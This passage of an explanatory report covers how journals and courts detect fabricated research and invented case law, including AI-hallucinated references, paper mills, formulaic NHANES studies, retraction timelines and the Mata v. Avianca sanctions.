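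Bik was describing experience with the tools and gave no error rates, and the figures for Imagetwin show how much it has screened, not what it caught. An editor who gets a clean result can be fairly confident that the picture is not an exact copy of one in the database, but the result doesn't establish that the picture shows a real experiment. The editor has the best chance of finding that out at submission, by asking for the original microscope or scanner file, because it contains more detail than the published version and an author who did the experiment should have it.

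### Numbers that cannot be right

Some invented results fail a simple arithmetic check called the GRIM test. Suppose a paper reports that 20 patients rated their pain in whole numbers from 1 to 10, with a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can produce 3.47. Possible means of *n* whole numbers are 1/*n* apart, so with 100 or more ratings every two-decimal mean is possible and the test can't detect an invented one.

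Other programs recalculate percentages, or calculate a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) from a paper's other statistics. These programs don't need a database, and they can check old papers as easily as new ones.

A failed test often has an innocent explanation. If one of the 20 patients skipped the question and the authors forgot to mention it, the other 19 ratings could add up to 66, which gives a mean of 3.47. An editor can settle the matter by asking for the ratings.

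These tests are best at catching summary figures that someone made up directly. If someone invents a complete dataset and calculates the statistics from it, as GPT-4o did for the cardiac arrest paper that fooled most of its reviewers, the arithmetic will be correct. A 2025 review, whose abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *AI for Scientific Integrity* (2025), found that programs for checking statistics, citations and images were promising but not yet accurate or reliable enough for academic assessment.

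### Why AI wording is weak evidence

The same review found that the performance of detectors of AI-written text also varied with the type of writing. Saha and colleagues later found that the best commercial detectors did much better on peer reviews, though they still flagged some human-written reviews that a model had only polished. These results may not carry over to manuscripts, which are longer and full of standard phrases.

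Polishing matters because many scientists write in a second language and use a model to correct their English. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* notes that most tests compare text written entirely by people with text generated entirely by machines. Earlier studies had not measured whether detectors treat native and non-native speakers equally when those writers use AI only for help. A journal that relies on published accuracy figures may therefore accuse non-native speakers more often than it expects.

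Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor way to find invented studies. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 manuscripts report invented experiments and are entirely AI-written, and that one in ten of the 9,800 honest teams had a model write up their real results. The detector would correctly flag 1,180 manuscripts, but only 17% of them would contain an invented study.

Journals can still use a detector to check whether authors have disclosed AI use as required. Some publishers also use one alongside other checks, and it may help editors decide which manuscripts to examine first.

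### What publishers report about their own screening

Publishers have released some figures on how much they screen and how much they stop.

| Organisation | Amount screened or received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| STM Integrity Hub, September 2025 | 125,000 papers a month | About 1,000 a month intercepted as suspected mill papers |
| STM Integrity Hub, June 2026 | 200,000 papers a month | About 1,000 a month intercepted |
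| Wiley, trial of a mill detector, reported in 2024 | Not stated | 10% to 13% of submissions flagged |
| Springer Nature, 2024 | 2.3 million submissions | 482,000 articles published |
| Springer Nature, 2025 | 3.1 million submissions | 539,000 articles published |

The Hub's figures come from two information sheets, STM (2025) and STM (2026). From the first sheet to the second, the number of participating publishers rose from over 35 to over 50, and the number of detection tools from 15 to 20. If both sheets are right, the Hub was screening 60% more papers but intercepting no more of them, so the share intercepted fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. The newer members may receive fewer mill papers, or mills may have learned to avoid the tools. But the 2026 sheet still dates its data to September 2025, so the figure of 1,000 interceptions may be out of date.

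Wiley's detector flagged a share of papers at least ten times the Hub's 0.5%, according to The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024). A flag only means that someone should look at the paper, while the Hub counts papers that publishers stopped. The gap could come from false alarms, mill papers that editors let through after checking them, or real differences between journals. An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, described by GIJN, found that suspect papers made up 2% to 46% of submissions, depending on the journal. The Hub's 0.5% is low by comparison, but its count may leave out papers that publishers stop with their own tools.

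Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* page shows that submissions grew by about a third in one year and published articles by 12%. These totals include rejections for every reason, most of them unrelated to fraud. The publisher used nearly 60 AI tools across its workflows in 2025, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature expands use of AI across publishing workflows*, and says it has added almost 200 people to its initial checks and integrity team. David (2026), a critic writing on the blog For Better Science, doubts that this is enough. He points out that *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, published 32,181 papers in 2024 and 47,363 in 2025. At the higher volume, the same checks would let through about 50% more fakes, though the growth doesn't prove that the checks got worse.

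IOP Publishing turned to the Hub in 2023 because its staff could no longer keep up with checking submissions by hand. STM says spotting retracted references or unusual phrases took a lot of time, and patterns such as repeated oddities in authorship were hard to see across many papers. Larger publishers have built their own systems. One told STM's consultants that its new tool had screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months. Some now have integrity teams of over 100 people, partly to handle the submissions that are flagged. The consultants' report says that too many false positives create "unsustainable workloads", so a publisher may have to make its software less sensitive to keep the number of flags within what its staff can handle.

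All of these figures come from organisations with an interest in looking vigilant, and none is a detection rate. HighWire Press' *Integrity at Scale* describes a programme that combined plagiarism and image checks with special screening for commonly misused types of study. Desk rejections then rose from 13% to 40%. Many of the extra rejected papers may have been poor or fake, but rejecting good papers would also raise the rate.

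### Papers mined from open health data

Health surveys that anyone can download have made it possible to produce a paper without collecting or inventing any data. The most popular source is NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews, medical examinations and laboratory tests. It covers around 10,000 people in each two-year round, and the latest round has over 700 variables. Someone with standard statistical software can pick a variable and a disease, test whether they are associated, and have a language model write up the result.

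In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that linked a single factor in NHANES to a single condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. General interest in health data also grew, but far more slowly.

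These papers use real data, so they are not fabrications in the strict sense, but their findings may still be due to chance. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a positive result when no real effect exists, so someone who tested 700 variables unrelated to depression would expect about 35 to appear linked to it.

Suchak and colleagues looked at 28 papers that each reported a link with depression and asked how many would survive if one team had done all 28 tests. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

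adjusted p = *p* × *m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / *k*,

where *m* is the number of tests and *k* is the result's rank. For 28 tests the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The link between depression and muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, so its adjusted value is 0.059, and it no longer counts as significant. Only 13 of the 28 links survived. The other 15 are not necessarily false, and this correction is a strict one. On the other hand, nobody knows how many tests came out negative and went unpublished, and counting those would make the correction harsher.

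The choice of years was also suspicious. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the NHANES data available for their question. Two papers examined the same link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, though the survey had diabetes data from 1999 onwards. Trying different periods until one gives a significant result would produce this pattern, but readers can't tell from the papers whether the authors did this.

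Other teams repeatedly published the same finding. Maupin and colleagues counted papers that tested the same link in the same population, with only small changes, such as to the years or age range covered. They found 12 such papers from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in a single year reported a link between chronic kidney disease and the "oxidative balance score", a measure of diet and lifestyle. Repeats appeared in the same journal 67 times, so some editors accepted a study that their own journal had already published. Maupin's team suspects paper mills but could not rule out that the researchers were unaware of one another's work.

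Publishers responded with new rules that changed what journals accept without relying on any detector, which makes the rules a useful natural experiment. Frontiers acted first on Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses inherited genetic differences to test whether a risk factor causes a disease, and that people can apply quickly to public data. From July 2024 it declined such papers unless the authors confirmed their finding with new experiments or data of their own. *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), the publisher's account, reports that these submissions fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% in a little over a year. Frontiers still rejected 5,513 of them in that time.

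Submissions based on NHANES were harder to stop. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* reports that Frontiers received 56 of them in January 2023 and as many as 286 a month within two years. The numbers kept growing into 2025, when Frontiers explicitly extended its rule to all papers based on simple queries of public data. It rejected 1,382 NHANES papers between May and September. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS also stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone.

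The 61% fall in one month is good evidence that the rule itself deterred authors, since few other factors could change so much so quickly. Frontiers had a particular reason to act and publicise the result, because its journals had published 29% of the repeated papers that Maupin and colleagues found. The publisher says those papers all predate its new policy and would not meet the current standard.

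A rule like this is easy to apply because an editor only has to check whether the paper contains new data, not prove that anyone cheated. It disadvantages honest researchers who have a good question and a public dataset but no laboratory. NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* quotes Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses such data. She finds the policies reasonable and expects them to lead to better science. The rule also doesn't test whether the new data are genuine, so the journal still has to take the authors' word for part of the study.

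The CDC, which runs the survey, states that once the data are public, the people who analyse them and the institutions that publish the results are responsible for the integrity of a study (CDC, 2026).

It is much less clear that the rules reduced the total number of such papers. Maupin and colleagues suggest that publishers may have diverted them to other journals. Authors can also switch to a different dataset. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* compared publications in 2022 and 2025 and found nine health data sources with more papers than earlier trends predicted. Papers using CDC WONDER, a collection of US public health statistics, increased 17.4-fold, and those using TriNetX, a network of patient records, eightfold. Papers using the typical source increased by only a fifth. Some of this growth probably began before the new rules, so it doesn't prove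 that authors moved from one dataset to another. But a publisher with a rule for NHANES alone would miss many of the new papers.

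## Sleuths, corrections and retractions

When a fabricated paper gets past screening and peer review, its readers may still catch it. Those who look for fraud and error in published research are known as sleuths. Most are unpaid and have no connection with the journal. Their findings can lead a journal to correct or retract a paper, but this usually takes months or years, and in most cases the journal does neither.

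### How sleuths find fabrications

Readers discover some fabricated references by accident. Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) describes an ecologist who tried to look up a rewilding study cited in a 2024 book chapter and found no record of it. Retraction Watch also reports on a librarian who found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist.

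Other sleuths search large numbers of papers for one telltale sign. One Retraction Watch reader looked for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", common placeholder names, as authors and reported finding over 300 suspicious articles. Tortured phrases are another sign. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained them, including one that mentioned "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" (presumably smart grids and smart homes).

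Invented data are harder to find, and sleuths often find them by comparing papers. Ben Mol and his colleagues noticed that two studies by the same group, published in *Fertility and Sterility* in 2004 and 2006, seemed to share data. An author later told the journal that one of the studies was "not actually performed", according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*.

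Investigators can also look for editors who let bad papers in. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each article. It singled out 45 of the journal's 18,329 editors, mostly for accepting unusually many papers that the journal later retracted or that readers criticised. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The comparison is partly circular, because retractions were one of the reasons for singling them out. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to each other.

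### From a comment to a notice

Many cases start on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and others start with an email to the journal. An editor asks the authors for an explanation and sometimes for their data, and may refer suspected misconduct to their university. The inquiry can end with a correction, a retraction, an expression of concern (a warning that the paper may be unreliable) or no action.

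李想俣 and 梅宝 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain after learning of references it could not verify. The commentary's authors admitted that they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references were in no public database. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, against the journal's rules.

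An inquiry can go much deeper than peer review. Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) describes how the *American Economic Review* investigated a 2019 paper about a work programme in Italy after the Second World War. An ordinary reviewer would be very unlikely to check the fonts, but a font expert found that images of supposedly mid-century documents contained typefaces too modern for their date, and the journal retracted the paper.

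Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports statistics that PubPeer published on its own record in November 2026. The site had over half a million comments. Journals had retracted 59,843 papers since it opened in October 2012, and 20,784 of these (about 35%) had a PubPeer comment before they were retracted. The median time from the first comment to the retraction was 10 months. These figures don't show that the comments caused the retractions, since a sleuth may also have written to the journal, or the publisher may already have been investigating.

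Most criticised papers receive no formal notice. Readers commented on about 12,000 papers before a correction and on more than 2,500 before an expression of concern. Including retractions, about 35,000 papers received a notice after readers had commented on them. According to Richardson and colleagues, PubPeer already had comments on over 105,000 papers by February 2024, and very few comments are positive. So at most a third of the papers with comments have received a formal notice, though some of the rest will have had only minor problems.

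Journals often fail to act even on strong evidence. If the same image appears in papers about different experiments, at least one of those papers misdescribes it. Richardson's team mapped 2,213 papers that PubPeer users had linked because they shared images, and journals had retracted only 34.1% of them.

### How long it takes

Fake references can lead to a fairly quick retraction, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Invented data and forged documents can go unnoticed for much longer.

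| Paper | Problem | Published | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility in Hong Kong | Fake references | October 2025 | Retracted December 2025 | 2 months |
| Editorial on academic freedom | Fake references | May 2026 | Retracted by November 2026 | 6 months |
| Biased algorithms in medicine | Fake references | September 2025 | Retracted May 2026 | 8 months |
| *PNAS* commentary on the ageing brain | Fake references, AI-made figure | September 2025 | Retracted July 2026 | 9 months |
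| *DARU* article criticising PubPeer | Fake references | November 2025 | Not updated by November 2026 | 1 year so far |
| Work programme in post-war Italy | Modern fonts in old documents | 2019 | Retracted by December 2026 | About 7 years |
| Plant oestrogens after menopause | Study never performed | 2004 or 2006 | Retracted | Nearly 20 years |

The table exaggerates the contrast, because not enough time has passed for a paper from late 2025 to be retracted after seven years. These are also cases that made the news.

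Two of them show that editors have their own reasons to be slow or embarrassed. The *Journal of Further and Higher Education*'s own editors wrote the editorial on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references were wrong or did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it after the editors could not explain how this had happened (Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026)). The *DARU* article with the fake *Nature* citation had warned that sites such as PubPeer were open to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism". PubPeer users soon found five references in it that do not seem to exist, Retraction Watch reports.

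Across all fields, papers are typically retracted about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch data cited in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026). That is not much faster than the average of 33 months reported for 2,047 retracted papers in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013). The average for those published after 2002 was 24 months, but this figure was biased downward because journals had not yet retracted the papers that would take longest.

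One pharmacology journal took between one and six years to retract a set of fake papers. According to *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology*, the journal had published each of them in about 126 days, compared with 130 for genuine papers, so its editors don't seem to have hesitated over them.

In November 2026 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that journals correct and retract papers too slowly. It recommended that journals finish most inquiries into single papers within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. The Committee on Publication Ethics currently asks only for a prompt response. The National Academies committee also wants journals to say when they first learned of a problem, which they rarely do, and to look for problems themselves instead of waiting for complaints.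 The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus called the timetable sensible but warned that some of the other recommendations repeat familiar ideals that are hard to enforce.

Twelve weeks would be a big improvement on PubPeer's median of 10 months, but most of the delay would remain. If a paper typically stands for 29 months and the first comment comes 10 months before retraction, nobody publicly objects to it for the first 19 months. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of papers, but it suggests that finding fabrications sooner would help more than investigating them faster.

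Journals can be slow even when authors want them to act. Elsevier was still investigating one paper a year after plagiarism allegations and the author's request to retract it (Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026)). A *Lancet* journal retracted a COVID-19 paper nearly two years after its authors asked for a correction (Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025)).

### Who pays and who takes the risk

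Publishers pay staff to investigate complaints, but volunteers do much of the detection. The Center for Scientific Integrity, which runs Retraction Watch, raises money for some of this work. Its projects include the Medical Evidence Project and the Sleuths in Residence Program.

Sleuths also take personal risks. Richardson and colleagues write that critics have accused some of vigilantism and threatened others with legal action. Defending even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be expensive for an unpaid volunteer. The ecologist who could not find the rewilding study asked to stay anonymous because she feared retaliation from the chapter's authors, although she had only looked up a reference. Someone who accuses a colleague of inventing data has more to fear. We don't know how many people notice a problem and say nothing.

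Richardson's team proposes giving detection, investigation and punishment to separate bodies, none of which has a stake in the result. At present a university investigates its own researchers, and a publisher decides whether to retract papers that authors may have paid it to publish.

AI has made it possible for small teams to run large searches, but people still need to check the results. In the large searches described earlier, the share of flags that were correct ranged from 29% for Xu and colleagues' checker to perhaps 91% for Topaz's audit, which already included human review.

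A false alarm does more harm after publication than before. During submission, an author can answer a query in private, but a PubPeer comment is public from the start and may stay attached to the paper permanently. A sleuth who had posted the 939 supposed phantoms from İlter's first audit on PubPeer would have made hundreds of baseless accusations in public.

### Paper mills are outgrowing retractions

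Richardson and colleagues also compared the growth of paper mills with the growth of efforts against them. They pooled experts' lists of suspected mill papers, which were usually compiled by looking for text or images that unrelated papers should not share. They then added papers containing tortured phrases, for a total of 32,786 different papers. They fitted an exponential curve to the number published each year, and did the same for retracted papers, papers with PubPeer comments and all scientific papers.

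A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. Suspected mill papers would double four times in six years, making them 16 times as numerous.

| Papers published per year | Doubling time | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Papers later retracted | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
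| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

The ratio of retracted papers to suspected mill papers would therefore fall by a factor of about 4.5 in six years. Luis Amaral, one of the team, told Retraction Watch that the effort was like emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon (*Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'*, 2025).

Of the 29,956 suspected mill papers the team found in the OpenAlex database, journals had retracted 8,589, or 28.7%. The team expects that journals will eventually retract only about 25% of all suspected mill papers.

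The trend lines project data up to 2020 forward to 2030. The data end before ChatGPT came out, so they don't directly show how language models have affected the supply of fake papers. Paper mills were already growing quickly without language models. Actual growth since 2020 may have been faster than projected, because writing a paper became cheaper, or slower, because publishers improved their screening.

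The estimates also depend on which papers people have found. If sleuths put more effort into recent papers, or if recent mills leave more recognisable traces, the count of suspected papers would rise faster than the real number of mill papers. Richardson's team admits that systematic fraud may always have been large and only recently become visible. The estimates could also be too low, since most experts think the great majority of mill papers remain undetected. And some of the suspected papers may be genuine.

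There are reasons to doubt that mill papers double every 18 months for long. If they did, their share of all papers would grow 12-fold every six years, and they would soon outnumber genuine ones. In Scancar and colleagues' screen, the share of cancer papers with mill-like text rose from around 1% to over 15% in about two decades, doubling only about every five years. However, false alarms could account for most of the early 1%, which would hide some of the growth. In both sources, suspected mill papers have been increasing much faster than science as a whole, but the exact doubling time is much less certain.

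Publishers can retract papers faster when they handle related ones together. In 2023, for the first time since a wave of conference retractions around 2010, most retractions came in batches of more than 10. *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone, during an investigation into suspected mill activity (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026). But Richardson complains in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025) that publishers often tell sleuths they will consider each paper only on its own merits.

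Databases can also punish a whole journal by removing it from their index, which makes it less attractive to authors whose employers count only indexed journals. Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial indexes, each remove around a hundred journals a year, but about ten times as many journals publish suspected mill papers. Removal also tends to move the trade to other journals. Richardson's team followed a business called ARDA, which lists journals where it guarantees publication. Scopus later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of its journals in general. ARDA dropped the removed journals and added new ones, and its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

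### What followed the *Lancet* audit

According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references when Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026. So only about 45 had received any kind of notice.

This looks worse than it is, because most of the papers were new. If the team's sample was spread evenly over time, roughly three-quarters of the affected papers had come out since the start of 2025. Few journals would have retracted them so soon, and many editors may not have known about them. Editors have had the audit's warning since then, but nobody seems to have published a later count. Among the individual cases, *PNAS* retracted its commentary within a year, but *DARU* had not updated its article.

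The delay matters because other people are using the papers. The university says that other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references, which also appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care. The team asked publishers to screen their old papers as well as new submissions. It also wants research integrity databases to have a separate category for fabricated references, so that people can track how publishers respond.

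### Retract or correct?

Experts disagree about what a journal should do once it has confirmed that a reference is fake. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They say that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

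David Resnik told Retraction Watch that whether a fabricated citation warrants retraction depends on how the citation supports the study's results. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper if the fake references are central to its conclusions, and mentions one paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. He thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental fakes.

PLOS's view that misconduct requires intent is compatible with both positions, because it concerns whether the author deserves punishment, not whether the paper should stand. The National Academies' committee wants to keep these questions separate in general. Committee member Dorothy Bishop, a British research integrity investigator, said that authors should not associate retraction with the stigma of misconduct.

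The strict rule is easy to apply, because an editor only has to establish that the cited work does not exist. But applying it to all 2,810 papers from the audit would produce two-thirds as many retractions as journals issue in an average year, which has been about 4,200 since late 2012. Many of those papers probably have sound results. Retracting them might lead readers to conclude wrongly that the data were unreliable, and reviewers might leave good evidence out of their analyses.

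Resnik and Topaz's approach avoids this but needs someone who understands the paper to decide what each citation was for. Since 91% of the affected papers have only one or two fake citations, editors could start with the 250 or so that have three or more. The number of fakes is only a rough guide, though, because even one can matter a great deal in a review article.

The *PNAS* commentary shows how difficult the distinction can be. Its authors started from PubMed numbers, which suggests they meant to cite real papers, and they might have been able to supply a correct list. But a commentary has no data of its own, so its argument depends heavily on the works it cites.

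The National Academies postponed the release of their report on retractions by five days because some of its references gave the wrong first names for authors. Hayadan (2026), an Israeli science site, reported that *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. The Academies replied in their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) that the cited works were all real and relevant. Staff had added references during the final revisions, after the citation check, and nobody had repeated the check. The Academies then verified every citation and corrected the errors before publication. They might have withdrawn a sound report if they had treated the wrong names as proof of fabrication.

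Nobody has yet shown that retracting papers for fake references makes other authors more careful. Harsh consequences could also discourage authors from reporting their own mistakes. The Hong Kong fertility paper's senior author asked the journal to retract it, which is partly why the retraction took only two months. He also stepped down as associate dean of his faculty, and his doctoral student faced disciplinary proceedings.

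## How courts find invented case law

The best-known case of AI-invented law is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador, and the airline asked the court to dismiss his claim because he had sued too late. Judge Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, sets out what followed:

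1. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a response citing decisions that supposedly gave him more time. Steven Schwartz had written it using ChatGPT. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for style, without looking at any of the cases.
2. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They listed seven that they could not find.
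3. The court searched for the cases, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.
4. On 25 April he filed what looked like copies or excerpts of eight. At least six of the decisions did not exist, and ChatGPT had written the copies too.
5. The judge read them. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. The clerk of the appeals court named on it confirmed that the court had never issued it.
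6. The lawyers began to admit the truth on 25 May, after the judge had ordered them to explain why he should not punish them. In June he fined them and their firm $5,000.

The airline's lawyers reported the problem within two weeks, but Mata's lawyers didn't begin to tell the truth for another ten weeks. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and found nothing, but he assumed that ChatGPT had access to something he didn't.

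The judge could recognise the fake opinions partly because they made no sense. Current models write much more coherently, so this test is no longer reliable, but looking up the citation still works. A US case citation shows where the decision is printed. The one given for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, where a different case appears. The court that supposedly issued a decision can also check its own records.

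### An opponent with a reason to look

Unlike peer reviewers, the airline's lawyers could help a client by checking the citations. If the cited cases did not exist, Mata had no authority for his claim that he had sued in time. Some courts also make the side that cited fake cases pay the other side's cost of finding them. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes an Illinois firm and partner who had to pay $59,500 to the firm that exposed their fake citations. Barago describes a case in which the court let a defendant refile a motion without the invented cases, but not replace them with other cases.

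Opponents can check filings very thoroughly. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, they reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

Other opponents don't check the citations. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabrications only after the court had demanded an explanation. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court urged lawyers to flag more of the other side's errors, because these might otherwise "persist undetected" and lead to a decision the law does not support. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes both cases. The court in a third case, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, discovered for itself that about half the cases cited in a brief were invented or otherwise faulty.

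If nobody opposes a motion, only the judge and clerks are left to check it. An opponent without a lawyer can object, but may lack access to the databases needed to show that a case does not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the official US federal records system charges by the page and that commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

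In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed briefs containing invented citations. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Judge Sharion Aycock responded on 8 June 2026 by taking all four lawyers off the case. Two of them came from other states, and she banned those two from practising in her district for two years. She also cancelled the trial. In 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*, the lawyer Rob Freund suggests that two clients were in effect paying for ChatGPT "to argue against itself". ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Aycock called the situation unusual. Such cases will probably become more common as more lawyers draft with AI.

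### A list of more than 2,000 exposed cases

The most widely cited list of these incidents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

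| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| April 2026 | 1,340 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last two from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

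The database grew by about three decisions a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day from mid-December to mid-May. It stayed at that pace until October, so the acceleration seems to have stopped. People may still be filing more and more fakes, though, because the database's growth also depends on how fast Charlotin can work. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Law that keeping up was starting to feel like "a bit too much".

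He also adds many decisions late. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports 2,203 matters in the database, 1,264 of them from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The database had only 712 at the end of December, so about a quarter of the decisions now listed for the years up to 2025 were missing then. The figures for recent months are probably incomplete in the same way.

By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 US entries in October, and lawyers for 587. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. In the UK, a barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

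Fabricated authorities are the most common type of error. Demir reports that lawyers or litigants also cited real authorities for something they do not support in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%). But courts seldom seem to write about such errors unless they have also found a fabrication. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's database from two weeks in January 2026, 47 involved something fabricated. The other three involved only real authorities that were misquoted, misrepresented or cited after being overturned. The database probably misses a larger share of misrepresentations than of fabrications, because an invented case is obvious once someone searches for it, while a misrepresented one can look like ordinary overstatement by a lawyer.

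Every entry is a fabrication that somebody noticed. No study seems to have checked the citations in a random sample of briefs, so nobody knows what share of fabrications gets past the courts, but at least some do. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas court warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained fabrications. Charlotin ran the brief through a checker he had built and found at least two.

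### Which lawyers and which tools

In the 114 US lawyer cases that Pfefferkorn analysed, half of the firms were solo practices. The lawyers responsible represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts called one of them out four times within 30 days. We can't tell whether solo lawyers or plaintiffs' lawyers are overrepresented without knowing how much of all litigation they handle.

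Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved tools from Westlaw, a major legal database. Vaquill found a similar pattern in its larger count. Of its 587 lawyer entries, 117 named a tool. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

Legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering can still hallucinate. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in *Hallucination Free?* (2025) that leading tools did so on 17% to 33% of queries, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. The rate for GPT-4 was 43%, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The tools have changed since then, so these rates are a poor guide to the current ones, but lawyers still get into trouble with them. In April 2026 a federal appeals court considered a brief whose author had used Westlaw's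 CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

General chatbots have not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or had the wrong name. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, an unchecked brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing a hallucinated one. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. The test included no models from 2026.

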